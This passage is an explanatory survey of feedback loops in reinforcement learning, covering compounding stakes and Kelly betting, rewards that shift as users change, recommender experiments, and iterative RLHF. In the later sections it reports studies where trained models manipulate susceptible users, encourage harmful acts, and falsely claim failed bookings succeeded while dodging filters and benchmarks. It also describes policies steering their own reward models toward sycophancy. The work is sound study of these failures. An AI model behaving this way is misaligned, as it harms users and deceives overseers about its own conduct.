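time average = lim (1/T) Σₜ rₜ(i), as the number of rounds T grows

Rewards are ergodic if, with probability one, a run's time average equals the ensemble average in every round. Otherwise they are non-ergodic. For a player who starts with 100 and stakes everything, the ensemble average is 5 in the first round and about 626 in the hundredth. The time average is zero, because the player eventually loses almost all of the initial 100, and a loss of 100 averaged over infinitely many rounds is zero.

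Rewards can be non-ergodic without ruining most players. At α = 0.25, the rewards are still non-ergodic because the ensemble average rises each round, but most players get richer.

### Two objectives, two stakes

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, derive the best stake under each objective. The tosses are independent, so the expected wealth is the product of the average factors:

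E[W_T] = W₀ (1 + 0.05α)^T

This rises with α, so maximising the mean gives α = 1 for every horizon. For long-run growth, take the logarithm of wealth and divide by the number of rounds. Since the share of heads tends to one half, the growth rate tends to

g(α) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5α) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4α) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1α − 0.2α²)

The derivative of the bracket is 0.1 − 0.4α, which is zero at α = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round in the long run. Growth falls to zero at α = 0.5, and at α = 1 wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent a round.

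The gap arises because wealth that compounds in small steps has a long-run growth rate of roughly the mean gain per round minus half the variance. A full stake has a mean gain of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so growth is about 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. Doubling the stake doubles the mean gain but quadruples the variance.

Making the learner myopic would not help. The expected reward of the present round is 0.05α times current wealth, so a learner that looks only one round ahead also stakes everything. The direct and shift terms favour the same choice here, though they often favoured different ones in the earlier loops. Optimising the long-run average reward per step, the textbook objective for endless tasks, would not help either, because it still takes the expectation over runs first.

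*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) compares compounding with additive repetition, in which gains and losses stay the same size whatever the player's wealth. If the player always stakes 100 on the same coin and may go into debt, about 86 per cent of runs are ahead after 100 rounds. The mean gain is then 500, with a standard deviation of 450, and the average gain per round approaches 5 in every long run. The mean is a good guide here to what a single player will experience, so maximising it is reasonable.

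### What a standard algorithm learned

A learning algorithm estimates the expected value from a limited number of runs, so it might miss the rare fortunes that make α = 1 look attractive. To test this, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with its default settings for 100,000 episodes of the game. They then ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from 100.

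The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. Repeating the evaluation a million times raised the mean to about 48,000, because the larger sample included more of the rare fortunes.

A constant stake of about 0.69 would produce the same median, so PPO seems to have stopped well short of staking everything, though it still staked far too much for long-run growth. At that constant stake, the true mean after 1,000 rounds would exceed 10¹⁶, and the average of even a million runs would miss nearly all of it. Limited sampling therefore weakened the incentive to stake more but did not remove it.

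### When a loss ends the run

The most extreme compounding loss multiplies the stake by zero. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considers a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and bets on them at even money. If a tip is right with probability q, staking everything multiplies expected capital by 2q per bet. With q = 0.6, expected capital after 20 bets is 38 times the starting amount, but only about one gambler in 27,000 has any money left. Staking a fraction 2q − 1 of capital on each bet, which is 20 per cent in this case, maximises the long-run growth rate.

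The delivery robot from the first section also risks a loss it can't recover from, but its earnings per trip do not grow. A learner that maximises expected reward therefore chooses the safe route if the horizon is long enough. If it discounts later trips, it chooses that route only when its discount factor per trip is above about 0.92. For Kelly's gambler, a longer horizon instead increases the advantage of staking everything, as measured by expected reward.

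Baumann and colleagues' theorems reflect the difference. The paper also defines a weaker, asymptotic form of ergodicity, which compares the two averages only after a long time. A robot that always takes the direct route satisfies it because both averages end at zero.

### A fixed top-up and a power-law tail

So far the losing player's wealth simply drains away. Many real players receive something each round regardless of results, such as a salary or a fixed budget. If the top-up is b, wealth follows

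W′ = A·W + b

where A is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability at α = 1. The top-up stops wealth from draining to zero, and lucky streaks occasionally lift it very high. The distribution of wealth, whether over many players at a late round or over time in one long run, now settles into a fixed shape. In 1973 the mathematician Harry Kesten proved that the upper tail of such a distribution follows a power law:

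P(W > x) ≈ C·x^(−κ)

The exponent κ comes from a consistency condition. At very high wealth the top-up is negligible, so one more round turns W into A·W. The chance that A·W exceeds x is the chance that W exceeds x/A, which averages to C·x^(−κ)·E[A^κ]. If the distribution has settled, this must equal the original tail, so

E[A^κ] = 1

At α = 1, the condition is ½(1.5^κ + 0.6^κ) = 1, and its positive solution is κ ≈ 0.51. With this κ, about 70 per cent of the players above any high threshold are also above twice that threshold.

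An exponent below 1 means that the distribution has no finite mean. By the identity from the first section, the mean is the area under the tail curve, and the area under x^(−0.51) is infinite. The average wealth in a sample therefore depends mostly on the sample's size. It tends to grow almost in proportion to the number of players sampled, because the richest one or two hold much of the total.

This happens whenever the bet is favourable on average but long-run growth is negative, which is exactly when the two objectives conflict. E[A^κ] equals 1 at κ = 0, falls below 1 at first because growth is negative, and is above 1 by κ = 1 because the mean factor is above 1, so it crosses 1 again in between. A somewhat smaller stake makes the tail heavier because typical wealth shrinks more slowly between lucky streaks. At α = 0.75, for example, the exponent is about 0.34. At α = 0.5 or below, typical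 wealth no longer shrinks and the distribution never settles.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) find that wealth develops a power-law tail in a model economy where everyone receives the same income each period. People bet on a public signal, and the true chance of a positive signal equals the average belief, so beliefs are partly self-fulfilling. Some people become very rich when their bold bets succeed. Market prices then reflect the beliefs of the wealthy more than the average belief, so prices differ from the true probability. For a wide range of parameters, the model reproduces the inequality found in real wealth data.

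### Training on growth instead of reward

If the designer knows that wealth compounds, they can fix the problem by rewarding the change in the logarithm of wealth. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues retrained PPO with this reward and got a median of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883 over 100 runs.

Usually the designer doesn't know how rewards depend on past results, so they also developed a method that learns a suitable transformation from data. It records a run and estimates the average squared size v(u) of the next change when the running total is u. It then computes

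h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), from 0 to x

and trains the learner on changes in h. The transformation stretches the scale where changes are small and compresses it where they are large, so that the fluctuations have about the same size everywhere. In the coin game the typical change is proportional to wealth, v(u) is proportional to u², and h is essentially the logarithm. If changes don't depend on the total, h is a straight line and the learner goes on maximising ordinary expected reward. They call h an ergodicity transformation, because for the changes in h the ensemble and time averages should agree.

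The median was about 17,500 with the learned transformation. A constant stake of 0.25 would give about 50,000, so neither version found the optimum. With 100 runs each, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Some training runs got stuck at staking nothing. An exponential transformation common in risk-averse reinforcement learning always led to staking nothing, because it suits rewards that slow down over time rather than compound.

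The method also did better on two standard control tasks. It was slightly better at balancing a pole on a cart when the pole was twice as long in testing as in training. When a two-jointed arm had to reach a target after one of its links had become longer, only the learner with the transformation succeeded. Rewards don't compound in either task, so these tests show robustness to a changed environment, while the evidence on compounding comes from the coin game.

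The method needs a complete run before each update, and its transformation ignores the state of the environment. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid the first restriction by adding an estimate of growth directly to the objective:

(1 − λ) · expected discounted reward + λ · growth rate

When wealth compounds, the growth factor is the geometric mean of the factors per round. Rewards in other tasks can be negative, and the geometric mean doesn't work for negative numbers, so Sheng and Baumann add up the rewards over N steps, take the N-th root of the sum's absolute value and give the result the sum's original sign. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, every non-zero λ they tried did better than the ordinary method, as did most values on the pole-balancing task. Both the median and the mean reward improved.

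It is less clear that growth is the reason. N was 2 on Lunar Lander, so the estimate is just the signed square root of two rewards added together, and compressing large rewards might help a learner for other reasons. But Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that an agent trained only on the growth estimate learned a winning strategy in the coin game.

They also describe temporal training, which keeps the rewards unchanged but makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode. Agents trained this way bet more cautiously because the enormous fortunes become too rare in longer episodes to turn up in training, so the sample average moves towards the typical result. The optimum itself doesn't change, since α = 1 maximises the mean at every horizon. The remedy therefore relies on the learner estimating its objective badly, and a learner with much more data could go back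 to overbetting.

### The dispute over growth rates

Kelly argued for maximising growth because a gambler who does so will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of any gambler with a different fixed stake and stay ahead. He added that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with ruin. Peters and Gell-Mann go further and propose defining rational choice as maximising growth over time, which they argue would make a theory of how people value money unnecessary.

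Most economists start from expected utility, which averages the value a person places on each outcome instead of the money itself. On this view, no single stake is right for everybody. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 article, Samuelson (2011) accepts that the growth maximiser is virtually certain to end up richer in a long game, but denies that this makes the strategy best, or even approximately best, for people whose utility isn't logarithmic. He makes the same concession about long games in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*.

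Both claims hold in the coin game. Suppose a player values wealth by its square root, so that four times the money is worth twice as much. The stake with the highest expected utility is then exactly 0.5. After 1,000 rounds of the same tosses, there is about a 96 per cent chance that this player is poorer than one who stakes 0.25. Yet this player's expected utility is about 4.7 times as high, because the other 4 per cent of cases include some vast fortunes. Peters (2011) objects in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that people can abuse the freedom to choose such functions to justify reckless behaviour.

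Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, shows how the two theories overlap. An investor puts a share θ of wealth into a risky asset with mean return μ and standard deviation σ. If the safe alternative pays nothing, maximising growth means maximising μθ − ½σ²θ². For a standard family of utility functions, maximising expected utility means maximising

μθ − ½aσ²θ²

where a measures aversion to risk. The two coincide at a = 1, which is logarithmic utility. The best share is μ/(aσ²), so an investor with a = 2 takes half as much risk as the growth maximiser, and as a approaches zero the investor approaches pure maximisation of the mean.

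Toda's main objection is that growth-rate theory can't solve slightly more complex problems, such as how much a person should save and invest while also earning and spending. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that a general theory of risky choice must include psychology. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility assumes ergodicity. They point out that the theory ranks probability distributions and applies even to a decision someone makes only once.

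Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which the growth criterion seems absurd. Somebody with $10,000 plays three rounds of either process A or process B. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A has the higher average growth rate, because taking logarithms gives the remote disaster so much weight, but B ends with $10 million more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Over 7,000 rounds, however, a player of B would be more likely than not to suffer the disaster, so the example is a good argument against using growth rates for a few rounds but a weak one against using them for thousands.

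The stake that maximises long-run growth can still lose most of a bettor's wealth, even over a long series of bets. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's method, which sets this stake, but reports a simulation that starts with 1,000 and runs for 700 bets, each with a 14 per cent advantage. Over 1,000 runs, the full Kelly stake gave a median final wealth of 17,269, but the worst run ended at 18. Halving the stake cut the median to 8,043, raised the worst result to 145, and reduced the share of runs that lost at least half their wealth from about 8 per cent to 1 per cent.

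*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe et al., 2021) found that participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains compounded and roughly linear utility when they added up, as growth maximisation predicts. Doctor and colleagues responded to an early version that compounding gambles are harder to assess, which can itself make people more cautious.

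### When the mean is the right target

Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that an expected value can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources. In the coin game, a small group is enough if it shares often. When players stake everything on separate coins and divide the proceeds equally after each round, a group of two still loses about 0.2 per cent a round in the long run. A group of three gains 1.6 per cent, more than the 0.6 per cent a lone player can achieve at the best stake, and a group of ten gains about 4 per cent, close to the expected 5 per cent.

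Sharing only at the end is much less effective. After 100 rounds, a group would need tens of thousands of members to have a good chance of including one of the runs that account for most of the mean. Sharing also doesn't help if everybody bets on the same coin, because they all win or lose together. In a related result, Robson, Larry Samuelson (not Paul) and Steiner (2023) show in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* that maximising growth is equivalent to maximising a utility when each person's risk is separate, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when everyone shares the same risk.

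Expected reward is a sound target for someone who can pool many independent runs before losses compound, or whose stakes don't depend on past results. Kelly's example of the second case is a gambler who may bet one dollar a week but not reinvest the winnings. A lone agent that bears its own losses over a long run has good reason to maximise growth, or to be even more cautious. If the run is short, the choice depends on how bad the worst outcomes would be.

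Training can hide which of these cases applies. A developer who averages rewards over thousands of simulated runs is pooling them. A deployed robot can't draw on other robots' earnings, but the company that owns the fleet can. If replacing a destroyed robot costs less than 910 points, the company earns more per trip from the direct route than from the safe one, even though each robot that keeps taking the direct route will eventually be destroyed. This assumes that robots fail independently. If one change in the crowd's behaviour could destroy most of the fleet at once, the company is in the same position as the players who all bet on one coin.

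## Loops that change what is rewarded

In the coin game, the stakes change but the rule for scoring a result does not. In other loops the scoring changes, so the same output earns a different reward later. This may happen because the people who judge the output have changed their minds, or because developers have retrained the reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score another model's outputs during training. A learner that takes account of its own influence can be dangerous when people's standards shift, but helpful when a reward model is being retrained to match a fixed standard more closely.

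### One person, several standards

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. This has a family of reward functions R_c, one for each cognitive state c the person may be in. The cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges an action. The learner's action a can change it along with the outside state s, with probability

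T(s′, c′ | s, c, a)

Each reward function can score every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. Bob, the user from the first section who does not want to see conspiracy theories, has two reward functions.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original judgement | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's judgement once convinced | 100 | −100 |

Showing Bob the theories convinces him, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's judgement at the time, as a recommender does when it learns from clicks. Over H steps, doing nothing earns a total reward of 10H. Showing him theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, or 100H − 200 in total. Doing nothing earns more over one or two steps, but converting Bob earns more over three or more. Over ten steps, converting him earns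 800, while doing nothing earns 100.

A developer who assumed that preferences are fixed would conclude that the system had discovered what Bob likes, because every reward after the first step is 100. By Bob's original standard, each of those steps scores −100. The developer cannot see this in the reward distribution, because the scores come from the person the system has changed. A more cautious statistic would not help either. Nothing in the example is random, so the total is the same in every run, and converting Bob scores higher on the average over the worst tenth of runs, just as it does on the mean.

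Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough.

Shortening the horizon removes that incentive but can create others. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a high reward immediately but then makes the user lose trust in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because it counts the later loss.

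### Whose judgement should count

If a person's preferences change, a designer has to decide which of that person's judgements the system should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table gives the result for Bob if he starts unconvinced and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Rewards influence that pays off later |
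| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in the starting preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | What the person would have thought without the system | Leaves him alone | Cannot help people improve on that, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system does not alter how it develops | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
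| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Permits clickbait and rules out useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designer selects | Depends on the standard | Somebody must decide which standard is right |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy beats for some versions without being worse for others. This requires a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a service such as a recommender that always has to show something.

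A system that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences gains nothing from changing those preferences as such, but it can still change them while pursuing something they value. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but hates it once he becomes one. A system that maximises reward by his initial standard pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores each step at −10.

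Existing methods resemble several of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues liken reinforcement-learning recommenders to real-time reward. They see standard chatbot training on human comparisons as close to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply that wins the rater over through flattery or by hiding information therefore scores well, even if the rater would have objected beforehand.

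A designer could avoid new mathematics by including Bob's cognitive state in the state s and using a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues answer that this either amounts to choosing real-time reward or leaves the choice open. A defender of real-time reward could also accept the arithmetic and say that, if the scores are right, converting Bob is best. That position assumes that the scores of Bob's different selves lie on a common scale and can be added. If the original Bob could raise his penalty to protect himself, the convinced Bob could raise his reward in response, and so on.

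Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so a formula that uses only the scores cannot treat the two cases differently. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob.

All eight objectives use expected values, but they differ in whose scores are averaged. The analysis is purely theoretical, so it shows which incentives exist but not how strongly real systems respond to them.

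### Recommenders in simulation

Researchers can observe what people consume much more easily than what they like. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of consumption, starting from the real histories of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated user picked from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The team retrained the recommender every month on the resulting data and repeated the simulation with eight kinds of recommender.

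The measure of diversity was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. On Amazon, demand generally became more concentrated as users followed recommendations more often. With one recommender, the coefficient for total purchases was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Under three of the recommenders, the overlap between different users' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm these effects were small, and each listener's own consumption was more evenly spread when listeners followed recommendations more often.

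From similar results, earlier researchers described a "diversity paradox", in which recommenders broaden each person's consumption while narrowing collective consumption. Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the broadening is only apparent. When they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the simulation over time, individual consumption became steadily less even, at every adoption rate and on both platforms.

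It is doubtful that recommendations cause this narrowing. The adoption rates included zero, at which users never follow a recommendation, so a decline that also occurs there must have another source. One possible source is the model of independent choice, in which 40 per cent of the items a user considers come from that user's most frequent purchases. The measure may also contribute, because the Gini coefficient is 0 for someone who has bought ten different items once each and rises as favourites recur, even if that person's tastes never change. The increase in concentration with adoption on Amazon is better evidence that recommendations have an effect, because only the adoption rate differs between those runs.

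Barlacchi and colleagues measure how purchases and listening are spread across items. They don't report how rewarding users found what they consumed, so a more concentrated market could occur with either a wider or a narrower distribution of reward.

### A field experiment on bedtime reminders

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. The increase persisted for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

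Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's learning. Before the campaign, it had shown some users so few celebrity videos that it never collected enough data to detect their interest. The campaign supplied the missing data, later updates gave more weight to related videos, and users stayed longer. Platform logs support this account, showing changes in the categories users saw and differences between users according to their earlier exposure.

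Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but the mechanism is less certain. A week of celebrity videos could also have given some users a new taste for them, which would produce similar usage figures. The design resembles the crossover test suggested earlier, because both groups received the same treatment once the boost ended. But a personalised recommender keeps its own record of each user, so a lasting difference may come from that record rather than from a change in the person.

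If Luo and colleagues are right, users' standards stayed the same and the recommender got better at estimating them. By the platform's measure this was a success, although the campaign had aimed for the opposite. Both main figures are averages, so they could reflect a slight increase for everyone or a large one for a few people who already slept badly.

### Training on users' ratings

A chatbot can influence the users who rate it more directly than a list of videos can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. In each round the model held conversations, and a training method called KTO made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.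 The updated model then produced the next round's conversations.

The model behaved well at first in nearly all cases but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It agreed with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or talked the user out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks. Williams and colleagues designed this last case so that users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

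The user's standard changes in only some of these cases. The therapy and politics conversations consist of a single reply, and the simulated user already approves of the harmful answer, so the model exploits a flawed rating without changing the person who gives it. The smoking advice and the discouraged bookings are closer to Bob's case, because an early reply affects how the user judges later ones. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps.

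In their most important result, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible therapy users while responding appropriately to the others, even when only 2 per cent were susceptible. They described the susceptible users as, for instance, gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent-minded. The model still treated the two groups differently when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

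A calculation of expected reward shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raises a susceptible user's average rating from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers everyone else's from 0.7 to 0.1. Encouraging everybody would reduce the mean rating by 0.58, while encouraging only the susceptible 2 per cent would raise it by 0.008. The gain is tiny, but once the model can tell the groups apart, no loss among other users offsets it.

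The average over the worst tenth of ratings also improves in this example, from 0.66 to 0.70, because the people who come to harm are no longer among those who give low scores. An objective that protects the lowest rewards, such as distributionally robust optimisation, would therefore not correct this harm. Williams and colleagues measured average reward and how often the model behaved harmfully, but not the spread of reward, which would have been misleading for this kind of harm.

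Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did little better at detecting the behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, even when every simulated user was susceptible, and any differences disappeared when only 2 per cent were. These benchmarks average over general prompts, which rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set, barely reduced the harm but improved the benchmark scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter didn't flag this subtler behaviour as harmful, so the model could still use it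 to earn good ratings.

Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a hidden scratchpad, its reasoning there almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

The results also held for larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but all the users were simulated. The closest real parallel is the sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier, which was trained partly with a reward based on the same kind of ratings. People noticed that model's flattery quickly because it was widespread, but harm confined to 2 per cent of users would be much harder to notice.

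### A game between policy and reward model

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices, then train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The policy soon learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, so developers often repeat the process and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the loop this creates.

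They treat it as a leader-follower game, known in economics as a Stackelberg game. The policy, with parameters θ, moves first by producing outputs y. The reward model, with parameters φ, follows by fitting those outputs, which gives φ*(θ). A policy that anticipates the follower's response maximises

F(θ) = E[r(y; φ*(θ))] − β·KL

where r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The parameters θ affect F both through the outputs and through the reward model that those outputs produce. Gauthier and colleagues show that the full gradient is the same as in ordinary training, except that each output's score r is replaced by

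r(y) + b(y), with b(y) = ḡ · I(y)

The vector I(y) is the direction in which extra training on y moves the reward model's parameters, and ḡ measures how the average score of the policy's outputs changes as those parameters move. Their product, b(y), is how much training on y would raise the policy's average score. Ordinary RLHF omits b(y). Gauthier and colleagues call its contribution to the gradient the parameter-steering term. This term corresponds to the shift term from earlier, except that the policy's behaviour changes the scoring rule instead of the data.

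In the failure called alignment collapse, the policy moves to outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated outputs.

### A case with a linear reward model

In the simplest simulation, an output is a list of 50 numbers, of which only the first three affect its true utility. Utility peaks at 10 when those three all equal 2 and the rest are 0. The reward model is linear, so it can represent "more is better" but not a peak. Under ordinary training, the policy increasingly exploited the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true utility fell while the scores stayed high. With the steering correction, the policy ended close to the ideal output.

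A version with a single number makes it possible to calculate where the loop ends. Let the true utility be U(y) = 10·exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at y = 2. The reward model gives the score wy, and large outputs cost the policy 0.1y². For a given w, the policy's best choice is y = 5w. Retraining on that output adjusts w until the score equals the true utility, wy = U(y). Both conditions hold when

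0.2y² = U(y)

which gives y ≈ 3.96 and a utility of about 3.1. At this point the reward model scores the policy's output correctly and the policy cannot improve its score, so the pair is stable in the sense used for repeated retraining. But the reward model would score the ideal output, y = 2, at only about 1.6 instead of 10. A policy that anticipates retraining knows that its eventual score will be U(y). It therefore maximises U(y) − 0.1y², chooses y ≈ 1.94 and gets a utility of almost 10.

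Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs that are lists of numbers. If the policy responds exactly to each reward model, its outputs stay on the line set by the reward model's initial weights and end up beyond the best point on that line. Each policy produces a single definite output, so its reward has no spread.

### Does foresight correct itself?

Gauthier and colleagues make claims about optimal foresighted policies that are hard to reconcile. They say such a policy is naturally self-correcting, because it discounts outputs that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. But they also interpret their theorem as giving a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overestimating them, and call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model.

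Writing out the bonus shows when the optimistic reading is right. If the reward model minimises squared error against the true utility U, then

b(y) = (U(y) − r(y))·k(y)

where k(y) measures how far a correction to y's score carries over to the average score of the policy's outputs. When k is positive, overrated outputs get a penalty and underrated ones a bonus, as Gauthier and colleagues say. In one case the correction is perfect. If the reward model is linear in its parameters and includes a constant that training can adjust freely, k equals 1 for every output, and r + b is exactly U.

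But k can be negative. Suppose a reward model has a single weight w and no constant, and scores helpful replies at w and insulting ones at −w. The true utilities are 1 and −6. If the policy is always helpful, the best fit is w = 1 and the average score is 1. If 15 per cent of its replies are insulting, the best fit is

w = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.75

The average score is then 0.85 × 1.75 − 0.15 × 1.75, or about 1.23. Without a KL penalty, a foresighted policy would choose to insult 15 per cent of the time. Training on the insults makes the reward model put more weight on helpfulness, which raises the scores of all the helpful replies. True average utility falls from 1 to −0.05, and the average over the worst tenth falls from 1 to −6. Foresight causes the harm in this case, because an ordinary policy that ignored its influence would never insult anyone, since insults score lower than helpful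 replies. Adding a free constant would let the reward model score both kinds of reply correctly and remove the incentive to insult.

Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the average score need not match the average utility, even if we can add any constant to all the scores.

The argument for self-correction also requires U to stay fixed. If U is the judgement of a user like Bob, a policy that anticipates retraining benefits from changing Bob's mind, because the next reward model will learn from his new judgements. Foresight therefore helps when retraining brings an inaccurate reward model closer to a fixed U, but it creates an incentive for manipulation when the policy can change U. This is why the argument is consistent with the research on hidden incentives, in which learners were safer when they ignored their later influence.

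### The correction in practice

Gauthier and colleagues add the bonus to the training objective with an adjustable weight and call the method foresighted policy optimisation. Calculating b exactly is impractical for large models, so they simplify it. For squared error, the simplified correction is

−(r(y) − U(y))·‖∇r(y)‖²

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The squared length cannot be negative, so this version always penalises overrated outputs. In the example with insults, the exact bonus for an insult from a policy that is otherwise always helpful is +5, and the simplified one is −5. The approximation is therefore safer than the objective it approximates.

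The first version requires the true utility, which developers do not know. A second version, called lookahead, uses the reward model's last update to estimate the error. If retraining lowered an output's score, the output was probably overrated.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human judges and also supplied the utilities for the simplified correction. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which are based on common misconceptions.

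| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified correction against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Simplified correction against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The larger gain is hard to attribute to foresight. The simplified correction uses the judge's evaluation of every candidate answer, while ordinary RLHF chooses using only the reward model's scores, so the extra information could account for much of the difference. The judge's utility is also an odd standard, since it measures how probable the text is under the frozen model. The corrected model declined to answer several questions in the published examples, including one whose answer was simply the United Arab Emirates. Qwen's instructions were to penalise confident falsehoods, which may have favoured such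 refusals.

Lookahead is the fairer test because it does not use the judge to choose an answer. Its estimate of whether the reward model was overconfident had the right sign in about 93 per cent of cases, but it won on only 30 per cent of questions, lost on 25 per cent and tied on the rest. The p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the training runs used the same random seed. The comparisons also left out the model as it was before training, so they don't show that ordinary RLHF made it worse.

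A win rate counts how many answers improved but does not measure by how much, so it cannot show whether the worst answers got better or worse. Gauthier and colleagues report true utility in the simulations, but the only spread they give is across five random seeds. This spread measures how much the result varies between training runs, not how much quality varies among one policy's outputs.

Their simulations with a small neural network as the reward model also suggest simpler remedies. Ordinary training stayed far from the best output when the network had two layers of 32 units and learned from the 50 latest samples. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. So did keeping all past samples, although increasing the memory from 1 to 500 samples did not reliably help. If the reward model retains the low score it learned for an earlier exploit, the policy gains less by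 returning to it.

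## Loops through the learner's own samples

A feedback loop can also run through the learner's own samples, even if its users, the stakes and the scoring rule stay the same. Frequent outputs get the most training, and rare ones may drop out of it altogether. One consequence, which Sinha and colleagues call outcome-level mode collapse, is that the policy concentrates on a few outcomes even though others are equally good. They argue that this collapse is inherent in maximising expected reward, but their mathematics supports only part of that claim.

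### Two equally good outcomes drift apart

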